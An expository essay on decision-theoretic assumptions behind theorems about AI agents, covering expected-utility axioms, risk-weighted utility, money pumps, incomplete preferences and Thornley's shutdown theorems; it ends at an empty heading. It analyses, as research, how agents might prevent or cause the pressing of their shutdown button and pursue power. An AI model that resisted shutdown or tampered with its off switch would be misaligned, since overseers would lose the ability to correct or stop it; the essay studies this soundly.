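# Choosing assumptions for theorems about AI agents: strong enough to prove something, general enough to cover real systems

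## What does a theorem about an AI agent have to assume?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as moves in a game, refunds to a customer or commands to a robot arm. Some AI safety researchers try to prove theorems about such agents, for instance that a certain kind of agent will let people switch it off, or that it will try to stop them. Proof is appealing because nobody can test agents that do not exist yet. But these proofs require assumptions about what an agent prefers, what it believes, how well it performs or how its builders made it.

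The results all have the form "every agent that satisfies assumption A has property P." The agents that satisfy A are the theorem's agent class. If P is something people want, such as deferring to a human, the theorem is a guarantee. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent outside the class has P.

If a theorist replaces A with a weaker assumption, the new class of agents contains all the old ones and some others. Any property shared by the whole larger class was already shared by the smaller one, so weakening the assumption can remove provable properties but never add any. A theorem that covers more agents therefore usually has a weaker conclusion. Occasionally the conclusion is only slightly weaker, because the original proof assumed more than it needed. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that agents describable as maximising expected utility (defined below) often have an incentive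 to interfere with their own shutdown button, and Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, later proved similar results for a wider class. With no assumptions left, the class includes random number generators, and nothing interesting is true of all its members.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) presents this trade-off as a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove an AI system beneficial. Neth examines the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot, unsure what a human wants, can propose an action and let the human veto it. Deferring is always at least as good for the robot as acting alone, provided that it maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization (replacing each probability with its value given what it has learned) and reads the human's preferences without error. Real agents may well not meet these conditions.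 If the robot gives some probability to misleading signals from the human, the guarantee no longer holds. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be "just right", but thinks people know too little about future agents to count on finding it.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Most of the assumptions concern preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it strictly prefers X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap. Neither an indifferent agent nor an agent with a gap has a strict preference, but a small improvement to one option, such as an added dollar, will make the indifferent agent prefer that option, while the agent with a gap may still have no preference.

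A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. In Thornley's lotteries, the outcomes are whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses them and the doubts about each. Completeness requires the agent to weakly prefer at least one of any two lotteries to the other. An agent that cannot rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty violates it. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high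 as Amsterdam, to rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. An agent that would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars violates it, though many people who say they would refuse any such risk will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence applies to mixtures, so an agent that prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

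Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number called its utility, such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Theorems that match a set of axioms to a description of the agent as maximising something are called representation theorems. The agent's preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75.

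Those lotteries have given probabilities, but most real choices do not. An agent's own probability for an event is its credence, so a mountaineer who thinks the weather is 80% likely to hold has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, with a richer set of axioms, both credences and utilities can be derived from preferences alone. Intuitively, an agent that would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

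Agents also act more than once, so we need two more concepts. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. For example, a policy might be "turn left at a wall, otherwise go straight". A Markov decision process is a model in which actions move an agent between states with fixed probabilities and states or actions earn reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small example in which the agent can enter a room on its left, a room on its right, or a state where it stays shut down for good. Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1 now. This setting adds the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that its developers trained it to do so. Thornley keeps the states and actions but drops the reward function,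 arguing that rewards belong to training and the theorems concern an agent whose training is over.

### One choice under different assumptions

Suppose an agent values outcomes A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0. It can have B for certain or take a gamble that yields A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise.

Without an assumption about how the agent's values affect its choices, we can't predict any choice, not even that it will pick A over C. If we assume completeness and transitivity, and that the agent picks whatever it ranks highest, we can predict every choice among sure outcomes: it picks A over B and B over C. We still can't predict whether it will take the gamble, because for a finite set of outcomes these two axioms give only an ordering, which utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 represent as well as 1, 0.6 and 0. With all four axioms, the distances between the utilities matter. The gamble's expected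 utility is 0.7, which exceeds B's 0.6, so the agent takes it. It takes any such gamble if the chance of A is above 60% and refuses if the chance is below 60%.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility describes an agent that cares more about how badly things might go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) surveys it among several rival rules. Under this rule, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each step up to the next better outcome, the gain in utility multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. For the gamble on A, the value is 0 + r(0.7) × 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility and the value is 0.7. If r(p) = p², the value is 0.49, and the agent takes B.

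The expected-utility theorem does not cover this squaring agent, because the agent breaks independence. It chose B over the gamble, but its choice reverses when each option is mixed half and half with A. The gamble then becomes an 85% chance of A, worth 0.85² = 0.7225, while B becomes an even chance of A or B, worth 0.6 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.70.

No single choice would have shown that the agent does not maximise expected utility. An observer convinced that it does would take the refused gamble as a sign that B is worth more to it than 0.6. The squaring agent is indifferent between B and a gamble on A when the chance of A is about 77.5%, so the observer would assign B a utility of 0.775, which would fit every choice between B and a gamble on A and C. The observer's prediction fails only for the mixtures. The observer calculates an expected utility of about 0.89 for the mixture containing B and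 0.85 for the other, and so wrongly expects the agent to prefer the one containing B.

People often choose like this. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But they also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. The squaring rule produces both if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the agent as $1 million. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that a small language model also weighted probabilities in a strongly convex way, as squaring does, when a prompt told it to be afraid, though its default weighting was almost linear.

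One could try to cover the squaring agent by proving something about all risk-weighted agents, whatever their r. This class also includes every expected utility maximiser. But we could no longer predict whether an agent accepts the gamble, since that depends on whether r(0.7) is above 0.6. We could still prove that no agent in the class strictly prefers a 60% chance of A to a 70% chance, because r never decreases. Assuming that r is convex, which means that the agent avoids risk, is an intermediate option that recovers half of what expected utility predicted. In that case r(p) is never greater than p, so no such agent accepts the gamble when the chance of A is below 60%. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) widens the class again, and with each widening the theorist must decide how much prediction to give up to cover more agents.

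### Three uses of a theorem

How strong the assumptions should be depends on what the theorem is for. If assumptions A imply property P, then an agent is at least as likely to have P as it is to satisfy A. This inequality applies to safety guarantees, predictions of danger and impossibility results, but people use it differently in each.

In a safety guarantee, P is the safe behaviour, and we can trust the guarantee only as far as we are confident that A is true of the system in question. Strong assumptions are acceptable here if the builders can make them true and check that they have. Our confidence needs to be high, because, as Neth points out, a single failure to defer might do something irreversible, and it needs to last while the system is in use. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), which concerns machines that act in the physical world, treats safety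 conclusions as conditional on assumptions about the system's dynamics, its estimate of its own state, its error bounds and its operating conditions. The paper proposes monitoring critical assumptions while the machine runs, with a filter that can alter or reject an action. It is much easier to imagine such a check for whether a sensor reading is fresh than for whether an agent's preferences satisfy independence.

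A forecaster who predicts danger has no control over which agent gets built, so the prediction is more convincing when its assumptions are weak enough to cover more of the possible agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that earlier theorems on power-seeking give only limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and situations, because they rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings. Tarsney's own framework still assumes expected utility maximisation, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". The defence is that this assumption restricts how an agent pursues its goals but leaves open what the goals are. That seems fair, but the assumption still excludes agents such as the squaring agent, which matters unless there is a reason to think that capable agents must satisfy the axioms.

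An impossibility result shows that certain conditions together lead to trouble, so a designer must give up at least one of them. Thornley's theorems are impossibility results about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The First Theorem has six conditions: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other options are available; its preferences are transitive; it thinks at least one step ahead; it prefers to shift probability towards what it prefers; it does not mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between; and it does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing whenever it prefers what follows if the button stays unpressed, and to cause the pressing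 whenever it prefers what follows a press.

Completeness makes it hard for an agent to avoid preferences about when it gets shut down. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It has six possible short trajectories, one for each number of facts from zero to five that it could discover before shutdown, and six long ones with the same range. Between trajectories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are complete and transitive, and its preference between two trajectories doesn't depend on which others are available, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers either the short trajectory or the long one.

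So a designer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave its button alone must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could learn to violate it and whether the violation would help. At first look, Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. For example, an agent that could not think one step ahead would be useless. Thornley singles out completeness for further work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops continuity instead. It gives obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying the instruction.

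Even harmless-looking conditions exclude agents that somebody might want to build. Thornley regards it as almost a requirement of sensible action that an agent prefers to shift probability towards things it prefers. The squaring agent lacks this preference. It prefers B to the gamble, yet it values the gamble at 0.49 and a lottery with a 10% chance of B and a 90% chance of the gamble at only 0.4785. The First Theorem therefore does not apply to this agent, but that does not make the agent safe to switch off.

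A theorem can be useful as a list of conditions to break even if it is weak support for a prediction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers Thornley's First Theorem as support for predictions of catastrophe, and objects to the condition that the agent does not care about tampering in itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent with some regard for human wishes might resist shutdown when nobody has asked for it and still think it worse to tamper with the button after a request. If many agents would turn out like that by default, the theorem is little help in judging how likely catastrophe is. It would still be just as useful as a list of conditions to break, since an aversion to tampering is one of the ways out that Thornley considers. Thornley doubts whether anyone could train an aversion general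 and strong enough to rely on. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement about what training will produce.

### Decision rules and neural networks

All of this assumes that it makes sense to describe an AI system as having preferences and following a decision rule. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that nothing in the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. No one can identify a part of such a network that represents utilities.

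A representation theorem requires only that the agent's choices fit the axioms, not that the agent has such a part. Thornley takes this view, and says that the game-playing program MuZero acts as if it knows rooks are more valuable than knights. This is a good reply, but it turns A into a claim about a whole pattern of choices, including choices the agent has never faced. It also makes some axioms suspiciously easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if preferring an option just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always does something.

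A similar trick works for independence. Suppose that getting C after turning down a sure B counts as a different outcome from plain C, namely C with regret, and that its utility is below −1/3. The gamble's expected utility is then less than 0.6, so an agent that refuses it is maximising expected utility. Enough relabelling of this sort can make any choices fit, so the theorem covers every agent and predicts nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this worry about triviality. For an axiom to rule out any choices, the theorist must first fix what counts as a difference between outcomes. Thornley's condition about tampering is partly an assumption of this kind. It requires the agent to rank two histories equally if they differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, so the attempt itself cannot explain a choice.

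## Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Many theorems about AI agents cover only agents that maximise expected utility. This restriction would hardly matter if all capable agents did so, which is what coherence arguments are meant to show. According to these arguments, an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory can lose things it values through its own choices, and a capable agent would not let this happen.

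Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, predicted that AI systems that improve themselves would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro added that such systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in essays of 2015 and 2019. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a simple version, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced:

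1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So these systems will satisfy the axioms and, by a representation theorem, will act as if they maximise expected utility.

The conclusion is useful only if knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales treats the claim that it does help as a third premise, and rejects all three.

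The first premise is easiest to believe when preferences are circular. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers job contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, the academic pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires the axioms, whereas in a coherence argument they support a prediction about what AI systems will be like.

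### What the theorems prove

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, if an agent breaks an axiom, no utility function fits its preferences. It does not follow that the agent loses anything, because the theorem does not deal with trades or sequences of choices, and neither does Savage's. People often miss this. For example, *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with showing that any way of deciding other than maximising expected utility is exploitable.

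Thornley's 2023 post *There Are No Coherence Theorems* collects many examples of the mistake from the AI safety literature. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley looked for a theorem showing that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility, and found that none of the theorems people usually cite shows this.

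Dutch book theorems and the complete class theorem come close to showing that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Dutch book theorems use sure losses to show that an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability, but they place no constraint on its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Suppose one policy yields 4 in rain and 0 in sun, a second yields 0 in rain and 4 in sun, and a third yields 1 in either. Flipping a coin between the first two yields 2 on average whatever the weather, so the third policy is dominated. The third policy also never has the highest expected payoff, because for any probability of rain, at least one of the others has an expected payoff of 2 or more. The theorem shows that, in general, the undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility for some assignment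 of positive probabilities to the states. But the example started with numbers for how good each result is, and the theorem likewise assumes that the agent can already rank all the results, which requires complete and transitive preferences.

Some readers of the post objected that theorems always have assumptions, and that an informal summary need not list them all. On this view, the complete class theorem is a good coherence theorem and still constrains any agent with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley agrees that it constrains such agents. The rest of the dispute is mostly about what "coherence theorem" should mean, but the missing assumptions matter here because a coherence argument is supposed to establish, among other things, completeness and transitivity.

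Money pumps are the natural way to fill the gap, and some agents are vulnerable to them. The squaring agent, for example, prefers a sure B to the gamble on A but reverses this preference when each option is mixed half and half with A. Suppose it is due to receive A if a coin lands heads and B if tails. Before the toss, it will pay a fee worth 0.01 to replace B with the gamble. If the coin then lands tails, it prefers B again and pays another 0.01 to switch back. It ends up with A minus one fee or B minus two, when it could have had A or B without paying any fees.

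However, the squaring agent loses only if it fails to plan ahead. If it foresees that it will switch back, it won't pay the first fee. If it can commit to the gamble, it pays only one fee, for a plan it values more. A money pump therefore needs assumptions about how the agent handles a sequence of choices, which the four axioms don't provide.

### A money pump for completeness

Completeness matters because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it. The dean's trick, for example, shows only that strict preferences should not form a circle, but transitivity requires more. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. This violates transitivity, but the dean can't exploit it because there is no circle of strict preferences. Completeness rules out this kind of violation because it rules out preferential gaps.

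Theorists disagree about whether rationality requires complete preferences. One argument for completeness is that an agent has to do something. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) claims that agents need complete and transitive preferences to choose actions. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that economists have often defended completeness in a similar way, but lists Savage and Robert Aumann among those who deny that rationality requires it.

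An agent with a preferential gap can still act, for example by flipping a coin. The money pump for completeness is meant to show that such an agent can lose money for nothing. Let A be a Fabergé egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B a lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. If it does, the same person offers to swap B for A-minus, and again it may accept. After both swaps, it has the egg without the dollar, which it strictly disprefers to what it started with. An agent that flips a fair coin at each step has a one in four chance of making both swaps.

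Unlike the academic, this agent never has to make a losing trade to act on its preferences, because they permit each swap but do not require it. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, and A-minus is worse than A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It can now end up only with A or B, and neither is worse than anything it could have had.

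The agent can follow this rule without completing its preferences. In a fresh choice between A and B, or between A-minus and B, it may still take either option. No utility function over the three options fits that pattern. B would need the same utility as both A and A-minus, which would make those two equal, but the agent reliably picks A over A-minus.

The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C, and that it prefers B to C. The rule would force it to take C only if B were worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so every remaining option would be worse than the one it gave up. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

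To follow the rule, an agent must also remember what it has turned down. An agent that has always owned the album may swap it for A-minus, while an agent that gave up A for the album may not, although the two face the same options from then on. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the part of the decision still ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the possibility of avoiding the pump casts doubt on this principle. Whatever rationality requires, an AI system can easily keep a record of its past choices, so the principle is an unreliable basis for predicting its behaviour.

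The rule needs repair when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent turns down $5 for a good gamble on $20, loses, and then has a choice between $1 and nothing. Both are worse than the $5 it turned down, so the rule forbids both, but it would be unreasonable to blame the agent for this. A better rule would compare whole plans, including what the agent will do if a gamble goes badly.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. In the egg example, it discards the plan to swap twice, because keeping A is better, and may choose either of the other two plans.

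Petersen distinguishes money pumps that force an agent to lose from those that only permit it to. An agent that avoids both kinds is invulnerable. Under certainty, even an agent with no foresight avoids the first kind if its preferences contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict, a condition weaker than transitivity. To avoid the second kind, the agent must look ahead. If it picks a plan by Petersen's rule and reconsiders at each step, it is invulnerable under certainty and uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If it instead reasons backwards from the final choices and applies the rule to them, it is invulnerable without that restriction. These results assume that the agent knows the structure of its decision, though chance may determine which part of it occurs.

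### The benefits and costs of avoiding exploitation

Bales accepts more of the case for completeness than Thornley does. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how AI systems behave, but finds no money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and will not trade a sure B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a 1% or 0.001% risk. The payment is not a sure loss, because it removes the risk, though it may look foolish. An AI system that counted the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would behave like this, and it isn't clear that anyone could profit from it. Theorists can keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use existing formal models of agents that violate it.

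The second premise, that capable systems won't be exploitable, is somewhat plausible at first. Developers work hard to make systems competent, AI increasingly helps them do so, and competition removes the less competent systems. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce exploitability. Bales replies that being completely immune to money pumps has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems.

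A money pump harms an agent only if somebody offers it the right series of trades or events happen to present it with the same choices. To exploit an AI system's odd preferences about a rare mineral, an adversary would have to know about the preferences, want to exploit them and have some of the mineral. The same adversary could also lie to the system or threaten it, and satisfying the expected utility axioms would not protect it from either. Teaching the system to recognise fraud might do more good than spending the same effort on removing the last inconsistencies in its preferences.

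Company boards face strong competition and often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. One majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. This is the same kind of circle as the academic's, though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies keep using majority votes, presumably because nobody pumps them for much money or because voting has other advantages. Bales admits that this is only an analogy, but it shows that competition can leave an exploitable structure in place for a long time.

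Satisfying the axioms may also take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent can't tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms. It can approximate the best choice and sometimes violate the axioms, or comply with them and give up on even coming close to the best choice by its original values. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because an agent can make the calculation manageable by representing the world more coarsely. He adds that a system that approximates an expected utility maximiser may be similar enough to one for many predictions. Still, when avoiding every inconsistency takes a lot of computation, it isn't always the competent thing to do.

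Bales gives another reason for doubt. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must remove or reverse one of these preferences. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse. So an agent with inconsistent preferences does not automatically have a reason to build a consistent successor.

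### Do incomplete preferences tend to become complete?

Even if an agent with preferential gaps can avoid losses, it might do better without the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it would, and that agents with gaps will therefore tend to remove them. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view.

Their example is a pair of people, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value the toppings as follows:

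| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even when two swaps would have given them pepperoni.

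They can fix this with a contract. Suppose that in ten of a hundred dinners the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, and in twenty others it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first kind of swap, and David agrees to let a coin decide whether to veto the second. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so the net effect is to replace ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both people prefer to mushroom. David gains 20 points from the mushroom swaps and loses 10 from the anchovy swaps, while John loses 10 from the mushroom swaps and gains 20 from the anchovy swaps.

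Wentworth and Lorell generalise the trick. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them. It can fill in the missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that it ends up with C as often as before, but with A more often and B less often. If no such trio exists, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect agents with gaps in their preferences to commit to more complete ones, or to modify themselves until they have them. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, it assumes that David and John agree about how often each offer will come, and that the two ignore the future while trading but consider it when they sign the contract.

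In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that David and John get stuck because they follow a poor rule of accepting a swap only if it is an immediate improvement. If they can foresee that taking anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they can take it without a contract or new preferences. If they can't foresee this, they don't know that they have missed anything. An agent therefore either has enough foresight to avoid the loss or doesn't know about the loss that would give it a reason to complete its preferences.

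A designer, or a training process that rewards good results, could still complete the preferences of an agent that never looks ahead. Thornley points out that this helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A-plus, a slightly better version of A. The other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B-plus, a slightly better version of B. An agent that picks A with probability p misses the better version with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time instead, always choosing B lowers that probability to 40%. Teaching the agent to look ahead could lower it further, so that seems the better option for a developer who wants a competent agent, but this doesn't mean training will produce foresight instead of extra preferences.

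Wentworth answers that real agents may look ahead and still not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to cover this case. Suppose the agent thinks that, if it takes B, it has a 50% chance of being offered A-plus and would accept with probability q. Then taking B amounts to a lottery with a q/2 chance of A-plus and otherwise B. If the agent prefers either this lottery or A, it takes the one it prefers. If it has no preference, it can take either without choosing a dominated strategy.

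This reply protects the agent from losses, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth notes that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is at best indifferent between keeping its preferences incomplete and completing them. Thornley concedes the point and calls it a serious limitation. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it could lead to Y. But if an agent with a gap between X and Y comes to prefer X, it will choose X, and its old preferences give it no reason to object. This matters to anyone who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make an agent safe, since the gaps could disappear without the agent resisting.

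Another worry is that following the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that gave up A for B will now reliably keep B over A-minus, so in that situation it acts as if it preferred B. Petersen replies that this needn't happen when the agent knows its options from the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick either. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. The agent can in effect gain new preferences when it discovers options it had never considered. For decisions with no chance events, Petersen proves a limit on how many of the gaps can be filled in this way. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then at least one option from each group always remains open. For example, an agent that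 can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums, but not eggs with albums, never ends up with a fixed preference for the best egg over the best album.

Wentworth objects to the mule example. Suppose an agent has no preference between a plan in which someone presses its shutdown button and a plan in which nobody does. If it picks one at the start and sticks to it, it may actively stop people from pressing the button or make them press it, even though it could have picked the other plan. The objection shows that a gap in the agent's preferences when it chooses a plan might not produce the behaviour a designer wants later. It doesn't rescue the coherence argument, because it doesn't show that the agent suffers a loss.

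The most defensible version of the coherence argument therefore claims only that capable agents are under pressure to maximise expected utility, not that they must. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes coherence arguments as a reason to think that systems with some goal-directedness may become more goal-directed over time. Bales thinks the possibility of being exploited probably pushes AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they meet often and where the risk is serious. This is hard to deny, since a trading system that kept paying for trades that returned it to its starting position would not last long.

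But pressure from trade only weakly supports the theorems that rely on it. They usually assume that an agent satisfies the axioms everywhere, and an agent could maximise expected utility in every ordinary transaction and still have gaps in its preferences elsewhere. Trade would do little to remove a gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, because hardly anyone would offer the agent trades between the two. Yet Thornley's shutdown theorems concern exactly these preferences, and a single such gap is enough to exclude the agent from a class defined by completeness.

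### Every policy maximises something

Even if the coherence argument worked and all capable agents maximised expected utility, we still might not know what any of them would do, because relabelling outcomes, as with C and C with regret, can make any policy count as maximising expected utility. For any policy, we can assign a history (a complete sequence of what the agent observes and does) a utility of 1 if every action in it is one that the policy might have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest utility available, so the policy maximises expected utility even if it consists of doing nothing or twitching for ever. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) and Bales both make this point.

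The same freedom undermines money-pump arguments. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences may be circular, or it may like bananas best at the first step, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third, and care about these more than about the pennies. In the second case, it has lost nothing. The three pennies are a loss only if we assume that the agent doesn't care which fruit it has at each step.

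Coherence arguments therefore face a difficulty whether the agent can care about anything or only a few things. If it can care about any detail of its history, it trivially maximises expected utility, which places no limits on its behaviour. If it can care only about, say, fruit and money, the axioms rule out a lot of behaviour, but someone has to show that real agents care about such things and avoid losing them. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is of the second kind, because it fixes a set of pizzas in advance and assumes that David and John care about nothing else.

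AI researchers often assume that an agent's utility is a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the reward at each step is a fixed value for the fruit the agent is holding plus something for every penny it has, and the agent may always refuse a swap. Then no choice of values makes all three swaps optimal. The agent should stop swapping once it has the best fruit, and if all three are equally good it should keep its pennies. The assumption therefore excludes agents that make all three swaps, but it also excludes agents that like variety. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such rewards also can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, unless the description of the current state includes the promise.

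Bales suggests two ways to find restrictions that real systems would satisfy. If future systems are developed from current ones, studying current ones may show what sort of goals to expect. There may also be general reasons to expect simple utility functions, for instance because they are easier to compute with. The agent's credences need restricting too, since an agent with strange enough beliefs could do almost anything in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

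Chess illustrates how much of the danger comes from these extra assumptions. Bales describes a utility function that gives one point for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, without limit. An agent with this goal would plausibly want to survive and gather resources so that it could win more games. A chess program that considers only legal moves in the current game can also maximise its expected score, and can play better than any human, but it has no use for survival or resources. Both agents satisfy the axioms. The prediction that the first will seek resources depends on the scope of its goal and the actions available to it, neither of which a coherence argument establishes.

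## Do today's language models satisfy the axioms?

If pressure from trade pushes AI systems only part of the way towards maximising expected utility, it makes sense to measure how close current systems are. Large language models are easy to test because they will answer thousands of questions about hypothetical choices at little cost. But the axioms apply to every pair of lotteries, and a tester can ask about only some of them, so the tester needs to know which finite sets of answers are consistent with the axioms.

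*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that, for several kinds of question, theorists have already proved representation theorems for finite data. Each theorem gives a condition that a set of answers meets if and only if a probability distribution, a utility function or a combination of the two fits all of them. A tester can check the condition without knowing the right answers. If a model's answers meet it, no other test of the same answers could show that the model lacks that kind of rationality.

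### Turning an axiom into a test

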